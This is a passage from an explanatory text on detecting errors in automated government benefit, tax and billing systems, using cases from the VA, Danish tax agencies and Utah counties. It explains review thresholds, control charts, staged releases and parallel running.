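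The data for the fixed year also has to be right, or the comparison will repeat its errors. The best choice is a year in which someone tested the meter or checked the file against original documents.

### Errors smaller than the threshold

In February 2021, the city of Covington, Kentucky, passed an ordinance on storm water fees that accidentally charged duplex owners for both units. They had previously paid the same as owners of single-family homes. The city later changed two words in the ordinance and refunded most of the duplex owners $45.40 (City of Covington, *City fixes 'drafting error' that led to higher storm water fee*, 2021).

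A check that flagged changes of more than $50 would have passed these bills. A limit on the percentage change would probably have caught them, since the owners were paying for two units instead of one. Recalculating the fee would not have revealed the mistake, because it was in the ordinance and the software had applied the ordinance as written. Finding the mistake required someone who knew what the city had meant to charge.

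Small errors matter more when they repeat. In the earlier cost example, reviewing the smallest deviations lost money because only 3 percent of them were errors and each error cost £400. With the same costs of review and delay, a case with a 3 percent chance of error is worth reviewing if correcting the error would save at least £915. A wrong cut of £20 a month exceeds that amount within four years, when it adds up to £960. An agency that counts only the first month's loss will set its review threshold too high for regular payments.

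Some errors fall below even a well-chosen threshold, but a random audit of unflagged cases can show whether those errors share a cause that the agency can fix.

### Wrong reasons behind a plausible amount

When VA began paying burial benefits to surviving spouses automatically in 2014, the payment was $300 or $2,000, depending on whether the death was connected to military service. A payment to the wrong person was therefore the same size as a payment to the right one. VA OIG's *Audit of Automated Burial Payments* (2017) found that 4,525 of 16,406 payments over six months, or 28 percent, were improper.

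Most of these errors, 3,591, were less serious because the spouse might have qualified by filling in a form. Staff had added these spouses to the veterans' records only after the veterans died, and the regulations did not allow automatic payments in such cases. The other 934, about 6 percent of all payments, were clearer errors. The department paid 786 spouses who were dead, made 78 duplicate payments and paid 70 spouses of veterans it wrongly believed had died.

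A death register or an up-to-date marriage record could have exposed many of these errors. The department changed the software in January 2015 to stop payments to dead spouses, but there were 332 such payments in a later six-month period.

The problem is harder with monthly benefits for survivors, because the reason for the award can depend on medical evidence. VA pays these benefits if, for example, a veteran died of an illness caused by military service. VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) covers about 8,100 claims that software granted between September 2023 and August 2024. The software sometimes granted benefits for a condition unrelated to service, failed to verify the claimant's eligibility, or set the wrong start date.

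Some links between medical conditions need a person's judgement. Task & Purpose, a military news site, reported that connecting hypertension to pulmonary hypertension requires a medical opinion. An award based on a false link can be for the same amount as one based on a true link, so its size doesn't show whether the link is true.

The inspector general estimates that at least 2 percent of the decisions led to wrong payments, worth at least $2.7 million. The sample of 160 decisions contained nine with payment errors, and the central estimate is 418 decisions, or about 5 percent. Because nine cases are so few, the inspector general chose to report the more cautious lower limit of 189.

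Nearly all the decisions also had legal or procedural faults, although the evidence supported most of the awards. Most decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. At least 7,000 letters left out findings in the survivor's favour, which normally bind the department in later decisions. Other faults were trivial, such as internal sheets that listed information in the wrong order.

The department reviewed automated decisions with a shorter checklist than it used for staff decisions. Reviewers checked whether the software had read the data correctly, followed its rules and reached the right outcome, but did not have to evaluate all the evidence cited or the content of the letter. The department argued that checklists for staff are meant to catch variation between people, which rule-based software doesn't have. That consistency is a reason to check fewer cases of the same kind, but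 a poor reason to check each one less thoroughly, since a wrong rule will produce the same error wherever it applies.

To find claims decided for the wrong reasons, a reviewer should decide a random sample from the original evidence before seeing the software's explanation. If the reviewer grants the same amount for a different reason, the agency has found a fault that comparing payments could not reveal.

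### Yes-or-no decisions

A decision to grant or refuse has no size to compare with a baseline, and the payment that depends on it usually starts or stops completely. In 68 of the cases involving living veterans, VA also stopped the veteran's disability benefits, for between five days and about eight months. A drop from $3,000 a month to nothing is the largest cut possible, but it also follows every genuine death. If VA had flagged every stopped benefit linked to those 16,406 burial payments, only about 0.4 percent of the flags would have been correct.

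A death certificate would separate the two groups far better. But the department accepted reports of a death by telephone and rejected the inspector general's recommendation to require proof before paying automatically. Its letters to families revealed some of the errors. One veteran visited a VA office in June 2014 to show that he was alive. In October the department still wrote to his wife about his death and paid her $300, so he had to go back and show them again.

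Denmark's valuation agency had a similar problem with refunds. Homeowners who had paid tax on excessive valuations between 2011 and 2020 could receive compensation. In September 2024 the agency began handling some of the cases with a "robot", a program that imitates a caseworker's keystrokes. The robot closed a case if the refund system showed no compensation, and otherwise left it to a caseworker.

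In February 2025 the agency said the robot had wrongly removed tax years from the scheme in nearly 700 cases. Folketingets Ombudsmand's *Vurderingsstyrelsens automatiske robotløsning førte til fejl* (2025) gives the agency's later account, in which the refund system, not the robot, had crossed out the compensation for years when a property's old use code did not match its new legal category. The robot ignored the crossed-out amounts and closed the cases. It handled 757 properties in about two weeks, and some owners of 33 of them were offered too little.

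"No compensation" was the right answer for most cases of this type, so the wrong answers did not stand out. But the refund system still stored the amounts it had crossed out. A rule that sent every case with a crossed-out amount to a caseworker would have prevented the robot from closing those cases without anyone seeing them.

The agency said that a caseworker would probably have made the same mistake, because the written instructions did not mention crossed-out years. Testing could also have missed it. The agency typically checks a small number of a robot's cases, for example ten, before giving it a larger batch. If 33 in 757 cases are wrong, a random ten will contain none of them about 64 percent of the time, while a random hundred will almost always contain at least one. But even with a larger sample, testers who follow the same incomplete instructions can approve a case without recognizing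 the error.

### Whether appeals already catch these errors

One objection to these extra checks is that the people affected can find the errors themselves. A homeowner knows how many bedrooms the house has, and a family knows who paid the undertaker. O'Neill encourages Fayette County owners to contest their valuations and calls the notice the beginning of the process. An appeal doesn't depend on past records, so it can expose an error that has been in the baseline for decades.

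But people can't appeal a decision that was never made, and an estimated 38 percent of the VA burial claims had no decision on transport. The Danish agency decided on refunds without consulting the owners, who could not appeal those decisions to another authority. Owners could reject the refund and contest the old valuation, but first they had to suspect that the offer was too low. Until July 2025, the law did not let the agency withdraw an offer on the grounds that it was too low.

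People also seldom appeal against errors in their favour. The 53 Fayette County households had no financial reason to complain about their low bills. A neighbour, Tom McNally, noticed the mistake in 2019 and reported it several times, but the higher rate was not due to start until January 2023. Recipients returned only 11 of VA's 78 duplicate burial payments.

Michigan's fraud findings provide the best evidence of errors that hurt people who don't appeal. Appeals there usually succeeded, and the state later reversed 70 percent of the findings that nobody had appealed.

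A low number of appeals is therefore weak evidence that few decisions are wrong. Appeals are more useful as leads, because when one succeeds, the agency can search for other cases with the same fault, including those of people who never complained, as VA did when it re-examined the 5,600 burial claims.

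## Errors that shift every case at once

The Danish robot and the burial software went wrong on particular kinds of claim, so staff could still compare bad cases with good ones. A fault in a tariff table, however, can change every output in a run. Comparing each case with its own history may then flag every case or none, depending on how the agency measures deviation.

### Five doubled bills

A small utility has five customers, whose bills normally change by no more than 10 percent between March and April. This April the software charges everyone double.

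| March bill | Correct April bill | Printed April bill | Correct ratio to March | Printed ratio to March | Printed ratio ÷ median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $45 | $90 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 0.90 |
| $80 | $84 | $168 | 1.05 | 2.10 | 1.05 |
| $100 | $100 | $200 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| $200 | $190 | $380 | 0.95 | 1.90 | 0.95 |
| $400 | $440 | $880 | 1.10 | 2.20 | 1.10 |

When an error doubles every bill, the median ratio rises from 1 to 2. The Hidiroglou-Berthelot edit measures each ratio relative to the median, and dividing the doubled ratios by 2 gives back the correct ones. Without a size weight, the scores are therefore the same as for correct bills, and the check flags nobody. A size weight doesn't help, because it raises the scores and the limits together.

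A fixed limit has the opposite problem of flagging too many bills. If the utility flags every bill that differs from March's by more than 50 percent, it flags all five. Every flag is correct, so precision is 100 percent, but a utility with a million customers would have a million bills to review. At 20 minutes each, that would take about 200 people a full year, and every review would find the same fault. If the software had added 20 percent instead of doubling the bills, the ratios would run from 1.08 to 1.32, and the fixed limit would not flag any bills either.

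The totals reveal the doubling. The five bills came to $830 in March and should come to $859 in April, but the printed ones come to $1,718. The median ratio reveals it just as clearly. The software has to calculate that ratio anyway, so the utility only needs to save it and compare it with the median ratio of earlier Aprils. The utility can also count the flagged bills. If a run normally sends 3 percent of bills to reviewers and today's sends all of them, someone should check the run before reviewing individual bills.

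### Which totals and rates to watch

Aggregate checks compare totals, averages or rates over many cases with their own past values. They can detect much smaller shifts than checks on single cases, because individual variations largely cancel in an average. If one household's bill typically varies by 20 percent from month to month, independently of its neighbours' bills, the average of 10,000 bills varies by only 0.2 percent. A fault that adds 3 percent to every bill is too small to distinguish from normal variation in a single bill, but it shifts the average by 15 times its normal variation.

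No single measure catches everything.

| Measure | A fault it can reveal | A fault it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Total charged | The software applies a tariff twice | Overcharges offset undercharges |
| Mean award | The software leaves out an allowance for everyone | One group loses what another gains |
| Share of awards cut to zero | A rent or income field arrives empty | Every award falls by a tenth |
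| Share of adverse decisions | A new rule refuses too many people | Wrong refusals replace right ones |
| Notices per week | A batch goes out twice, or not at all | The right number of notices, all of them wrong |

In Arkansas, for example, almost as many people gained care hours as lost them, so the mean could have stayed fairly steady.

An agency can also compare a total with a forecast, as Norway did when it found that its new home values would bring in more revenue than the budget assumed. But a rise that managers planned, as with Robodebt's notices and Michigan's fraud findings, won't alarm them. Managers couldn't tell from volume alone whether the extra notices were right, but the increase was a good reason to check a random sample by hand.

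### Control charts

The usual tool for judging whether a rate has moved far enough to matter is the control chart, which the engineer Walter Shewhart devised in the 1920s to monitor factory production. An agency plots the rate each week and investigates when a point falls outside the chart's limits.

If the agency makes n awards a week, and each has the same chance p of falling to zero independently of the others, the weekly share has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). The limits lie three standard deviations either side of the average:

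p ± 3√(p(1−p)/n)

If an office makes 10,000 awards a week and normally cuts 2 percent of them to zero, the standard deviation of the weekly rate is √(0.02 × 0.98/10,000) = 0.0014, or 0.14 percentage points. Limits set three standard deviations either side of the normal rate are therefore about 1.6 and 2.4 percent. An ordinary week has about 200 such cuts, and anything from 158 to 242 is within the limits. The count would fall outside them by chance alone about once in 370 weeks, or seven years.

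A fault that wrongly cuts another 100 awards a week to zero raises the weekly total to about 300, which is visible on the chart in the first week. A fault that affects 20 awards a week will usually stay inside the limits, but it may produce a long run of weeks above the average of 200. Many users of control charts therefore also investigate when, say, eight points in a row lie above the average. If each week is equally likely to be above or below the average, the chance that any given eight weeks in a row are all above it is 1 in 256.

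An alarm is also useful when the count falls below the lower limit. If only 50 awards fall to zero in a week, the software may have stopped processing reports of new income.

### Why real data need wider limits

The formula accounts only for random variation in which cases turn up and assumes that the underlying chance stays constant. In a benefit office, that chance changes when seasonal jobs begin, a large employer closes, or staff process a backlog of income reports in one week.

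Suppose the true chance of a cut to zero averages 2 percent but varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Adding the 0.14 points of sampling variation gives a total standard deviation of √(0.14² + 0.3²), or about 0.33 points. The three-standard-deviation limits should then be about 1 and 3 percent. An office that kept the formula's limits of 1.6 and 2.4 percent would have a false alarm roughly one week in five, and its staff would soon learn to ignore the chart.

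The formula's limits narrow as the number of awards grows, so more data cause more false alarms. With a million awards a week, the limits are 1.96 and 2.04 percent, and the weekly rate would fall outside them nearly nine weeks in ten even if nothing was wrong. The remedy is to calculate the spread from the weekly rates themselves, using a period when the system was known to work.

Wider limits miss more faults. With an upper limit of 3 percent, a fault that wrongly stopped 80 payments a week would usually go undetected. An office can recover some of the lost sensitivity by removing variation it can predict, such as by comparing each week with the same week in earlier years. It can also chart groups separately, since a fault that affects only self-employed claimants may barely change the overall rate. But small groups have wide limits. In a local office with 400 awards a week, the upper limit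 from the formula is about 4.1 percent, so the number of awards cut to zero would have to rise from the usual eight to 17 before the chart gave an alarm. And 250 charts that each give a false alarm every 370 weeks on average would together give about two every three weeks.

### Stopping the whole run

If an aggregate check fails, the agency has to decide whether to hold the whole run. The cost rule applies here as it does to single awards. Say an analyst needs a day to investigate, at a cost of £300, and a one-day delay does £2 of harm to each of 10,000 households. If a fault in every award would cost £400 per household and the analyst has a 90 percent chance of finding it, the break-even probability is

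(£300 + £20,000) / (0.9 × £4,000,000 + £20,000) = about 0.6 percent

A 1 percent chance that every award is wrong justifies a one-day hold. If the fault would affect only 100 of the awards, the chance would have to reach 36 percent to justify holding every award, and the agency would do better to hold only the suspicious group and release the rest.

### Denmark's missing land tax

In May 2026, land tax was missing from the tax statements of about 200,000 Danish homeowners. Until the end of 2023, homeowners paid this tax to their municipality twice a year. Skat's *See your property tax for 2024 in your preliminary income assessment* explains that since 2024 the state has collected it together with the tax on the whole property, through the preliminary income assessment and the later tax assessment notice. A missing land tax charge is now one absent line in a longer statement, so an owner can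 more easily overlook it.

The choice of measure would have strongly affected whether a check caught the error. Denmark published preliminary valuations of about 1.8 million homes in 2023, so the 200,000 affected homes were roughly 11 percent of the total. If they were typical, total land tax would have fallen by about 11 percent. The median bill would have fallen much less, to what had been the 44th percentile. But the share of homeowners with no land tax would have risen by 11 percentage points, which would have exceeded any plausible control limit.

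Comparing the figures within each statement could have identified each affected owner, because someone who pays tax on a home's whole value normally owes tax on the land too. The tax authority could run either test before sending any statements.

Another Danish error, reported that November, was too small to show up in most totals. According to Politiken's *»Der er desværre sket en systemfejl«* (2026), an agency in the tax administration had transferred wrong valuation figures to the system that calculates personal tax, and the owners of about 12,000 homes got wrong tax demands. Those homes were less than 1 percent of the country's total. Agencies often check a transfer by comparing the sum of the figures sent with the sum received, but the sums also agree when the sender picks the wrong figures. To catch that error, an agency has to compare each home's value in the receiving system with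 the valuation register.

### Wasatch County's 21 percent

A single case can also move a total. In 2019 the tax roll of Wasatch County, Utah, listed a 1,570-square-foot house with a market value of more than $987 million. The roll overstated the house's taxable value, which should have been $302,000, by about $543 million. The county assessor's best guess was that someone in the office had dropped a phone on a keyboard, Deseret News reported.

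The error, which probably dates from May, then carried into the tax rate, as in Porter County. The Utah State Tax Commission certified the rate, and notices went out in July. That one wrong value made the rate too low, so everyone in the county paid slightly less than they should have. Checking any single bill would not have revealed such a small drop.

The error was visible in the aggregate, because officials projected that the county's property value would grow by 21 percent in one year. When the county manager, Mike Davis, asked about the extra revenue, the assessor's office attributed it to growth. This was believable because Wasatch was among the fastest-growing counties in the country. "I did ask the question," Davis said, but he didn't pursue it.

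In October the county's clerk and auditor read a list of the 25 largest taxpayers and saw the house. By then five public bodies had budgeted for money that did not exist:

| Public body | Shortfall |
|---|---|
| Wasatch County School District | nearly $4.4 million |
| Wasatch County | more than $1 million |
| Wasatch County Fire District | about $253,000 |
| Central Utah Water | about $217,000 |
| Wasatch County Parks District | about $138,000 |

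The school district had distrusted the 21 percent figure enough to budget conservatively, which it said reduced the harm. It still expected to draw on its reserves and to cancel or postpone building projects. Taxpayers faced higher rates, probably for three years, to make up the difference.

Growth was a real cause of the increase, but it was a dangerous explanation because it accounted for the direction of the change and nobody checked whether it also accounted for the size. If the county's taxable property had been worth $5 billion the year before, the house alone would have contributed about 11 of the 21 points. An official who wants to dismiss an alarm by citing growth should have to show how many points come from new buildings, how many from higher prices and how many from the ten largest individual changes. Finding those ten changes takes one sorted list, like the one that eventually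 revealed the error.

Comparing the total with the median also helps, because both go up when prices rise across a county, but only the total jumps when one house gains $987 million.

### Errors that cancel

The opposite problem is a total that doesn't move when many outputs are wrong. In September 2026 the Danish tax authorities admitted that a fault in the valuation model had affected about 100,000 flats, a third of the country's owner-occupied flats. Elmelund (2026) reported in *100.000 ejendomsvurderinger lavet forkert* that the model valued some flats too high and others too low, and that about 20,000 valuations were off by more than 20 percent.

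Suppose a system values half the flats in a city 15 percent too high and the other half 15 percent too low. If the two halves are worth the same in total, the errors cancel and the citywide total is exactly right. To catch this, an agency has to track the spread of the errors as well as their average, for example by measuring the share of valuations that differ from a later sale price by more than 20 percent. That share can rise even if the average error stays at zero.

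The valuation agency's director called the error regrettable but denied that it caused major problems for most of the 100,000 owners. The figures partly support this, since about 80,000 valuations were within 20 percent. But Denmark's 20 percent margin was meant to allow for uncertainty in sale prices, so it is a weaker excuse for an error the agency can identify and correct.

In December the agency announced that it would automatically correct about one in three of the valuations, those where it expected a change of more than 20 percent or at least DKK 300,000, according to B.T.'s *100.000 ejerlejligheder kan ende med ny ejendomsvurdering* (2026). It will contact the other owners, who can ask for a new valuation. A 3 percent error on a flat worth DKK 10 million is therefore corrected automatically, but a 19 percent error on one worth DKK 1 million isn't. Owners whose flats the model undervalued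 have little reason to ask, so the remaining errors will probably no longer cancel out and will leave values too low on average.

The agency had meanwhile found another fault, in about 30,000 single-storey shop and office properties. *Skat retter fejl* (Hvidtfeldt-Bøjlesen, 2026) reports that correcting it raises land values by more than 70 percent, and quotes a tax adviser who doubts the basis for the new figures. An average for this type of property would jump sharply in the year of the correction but show nothing unusual in the years when the values were wrong. Whoever keeps the chart should mark the correction and start a new baseline there, once someone outside the team that made the change has tested the new values.

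### Releasing a small batch first

Aggregate checks require a run of cases, but the run doesn't have to include everyone. In a staged release, an agency sends out a small batch, waits for the results and then sends a larger one.

In 2016 Norway's tax authority had to apologise to around 25,000 sole proprietors because a new tax form had miscalculated what they owed. One was told on a Tuesday to expect a refund of just over NOK 15,000, then on the Friday that there would probably be none, according to NewsInEnglish.no's *New tax form miscalculated tax owed* (2016). If the authority had begun with 500 people and found the fault equally fast, about 24,500 would not have received the wrong figure.

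The batch has to be large enough to include an affected case. If a fault affects a share q of cases, a random batch of n contains at least one affected case with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance, n has to be about 3/q, which is 300 cases for a fault that affects one in a hundred and 3,000 for one in a thousand. A random batch of 50 Danish statements would almost certainly have included someone without land tax, though somebody would still have had to read the statements and notice.

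If everyone else stays on the old system for now, a random batch also lets the office compare the two systems in the same week. Say the new software cuts 4 percent of 1,000 awards to zero in a week when the old software cuts 2 percent of the rest. The gap is about four and a half times what chance would normally produce. Seasonal work and factory closures affect both groups alike, so the office doesn't need the wider limits it would use to compare one week with another.

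A successful batch is evidence only about the process the agency tested. Once HMRC had moved the payroll check, for example, it could no longer use its Child Benefit pilot to predict how many eligible families would lose their payments. The low contact rate in Robodebt's pilots was a warning, but the department expanded the scheme anyway. An agency should therefore write down beforehand which results would stop the next stage.

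The people in the first batch also bear more risk than everyone else, so they should not have to repay a debt or lose a payment until staff have checked the batch. Some changes can't be made in stages, such as a pension increase that by law must reach everyone on the same day.

### Running the old and new systems side by side

For those changes, an agency can use parallel running, in which the old and new systems process the same cases but only one sends anything out. Each person's circumstances are the same in both calculations, so any difference in the results comes from the software, its settings or the data each system reads.

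An office might run 10,000 awards through both the old system and the new one. If 9,200 match to the penny, 700 differ by exactly the amount that a new allowance should add, and 100 differ for no known reason, staff can start with the 100. They should group these cases before reading them one by one. If 60 belong to self-employed claimants, the office has probably found one fault rather than 60. Staff should also check the 700. If the office expected the allowance to reach 900 people, 200 are missing, and their awards are among those that matched.

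This method would expose the doubled bills immediately. It would also expose a fault that added a tenth of a percent to every bill, which a single-case threshold and a control chart would both miss. But it can't find an error that both systems share, such as the faulty price index behind the 1999 Social Security increase.

Parallel running is also expensive, because staff have to keep the old system working. After a major reform, the old system may be unable to apply the new law at all. In that case, the office can turn off the new rules in the new system, confirm that it reproduces the old awards, and turn the rules on one at a time. After each step, it compares the change in the total with what that rule should cost. If an allowance of £10 a week for 700 households adds £70,000 a week instead of £7,000, the office has found a misplaced decimal point before paying anyone.
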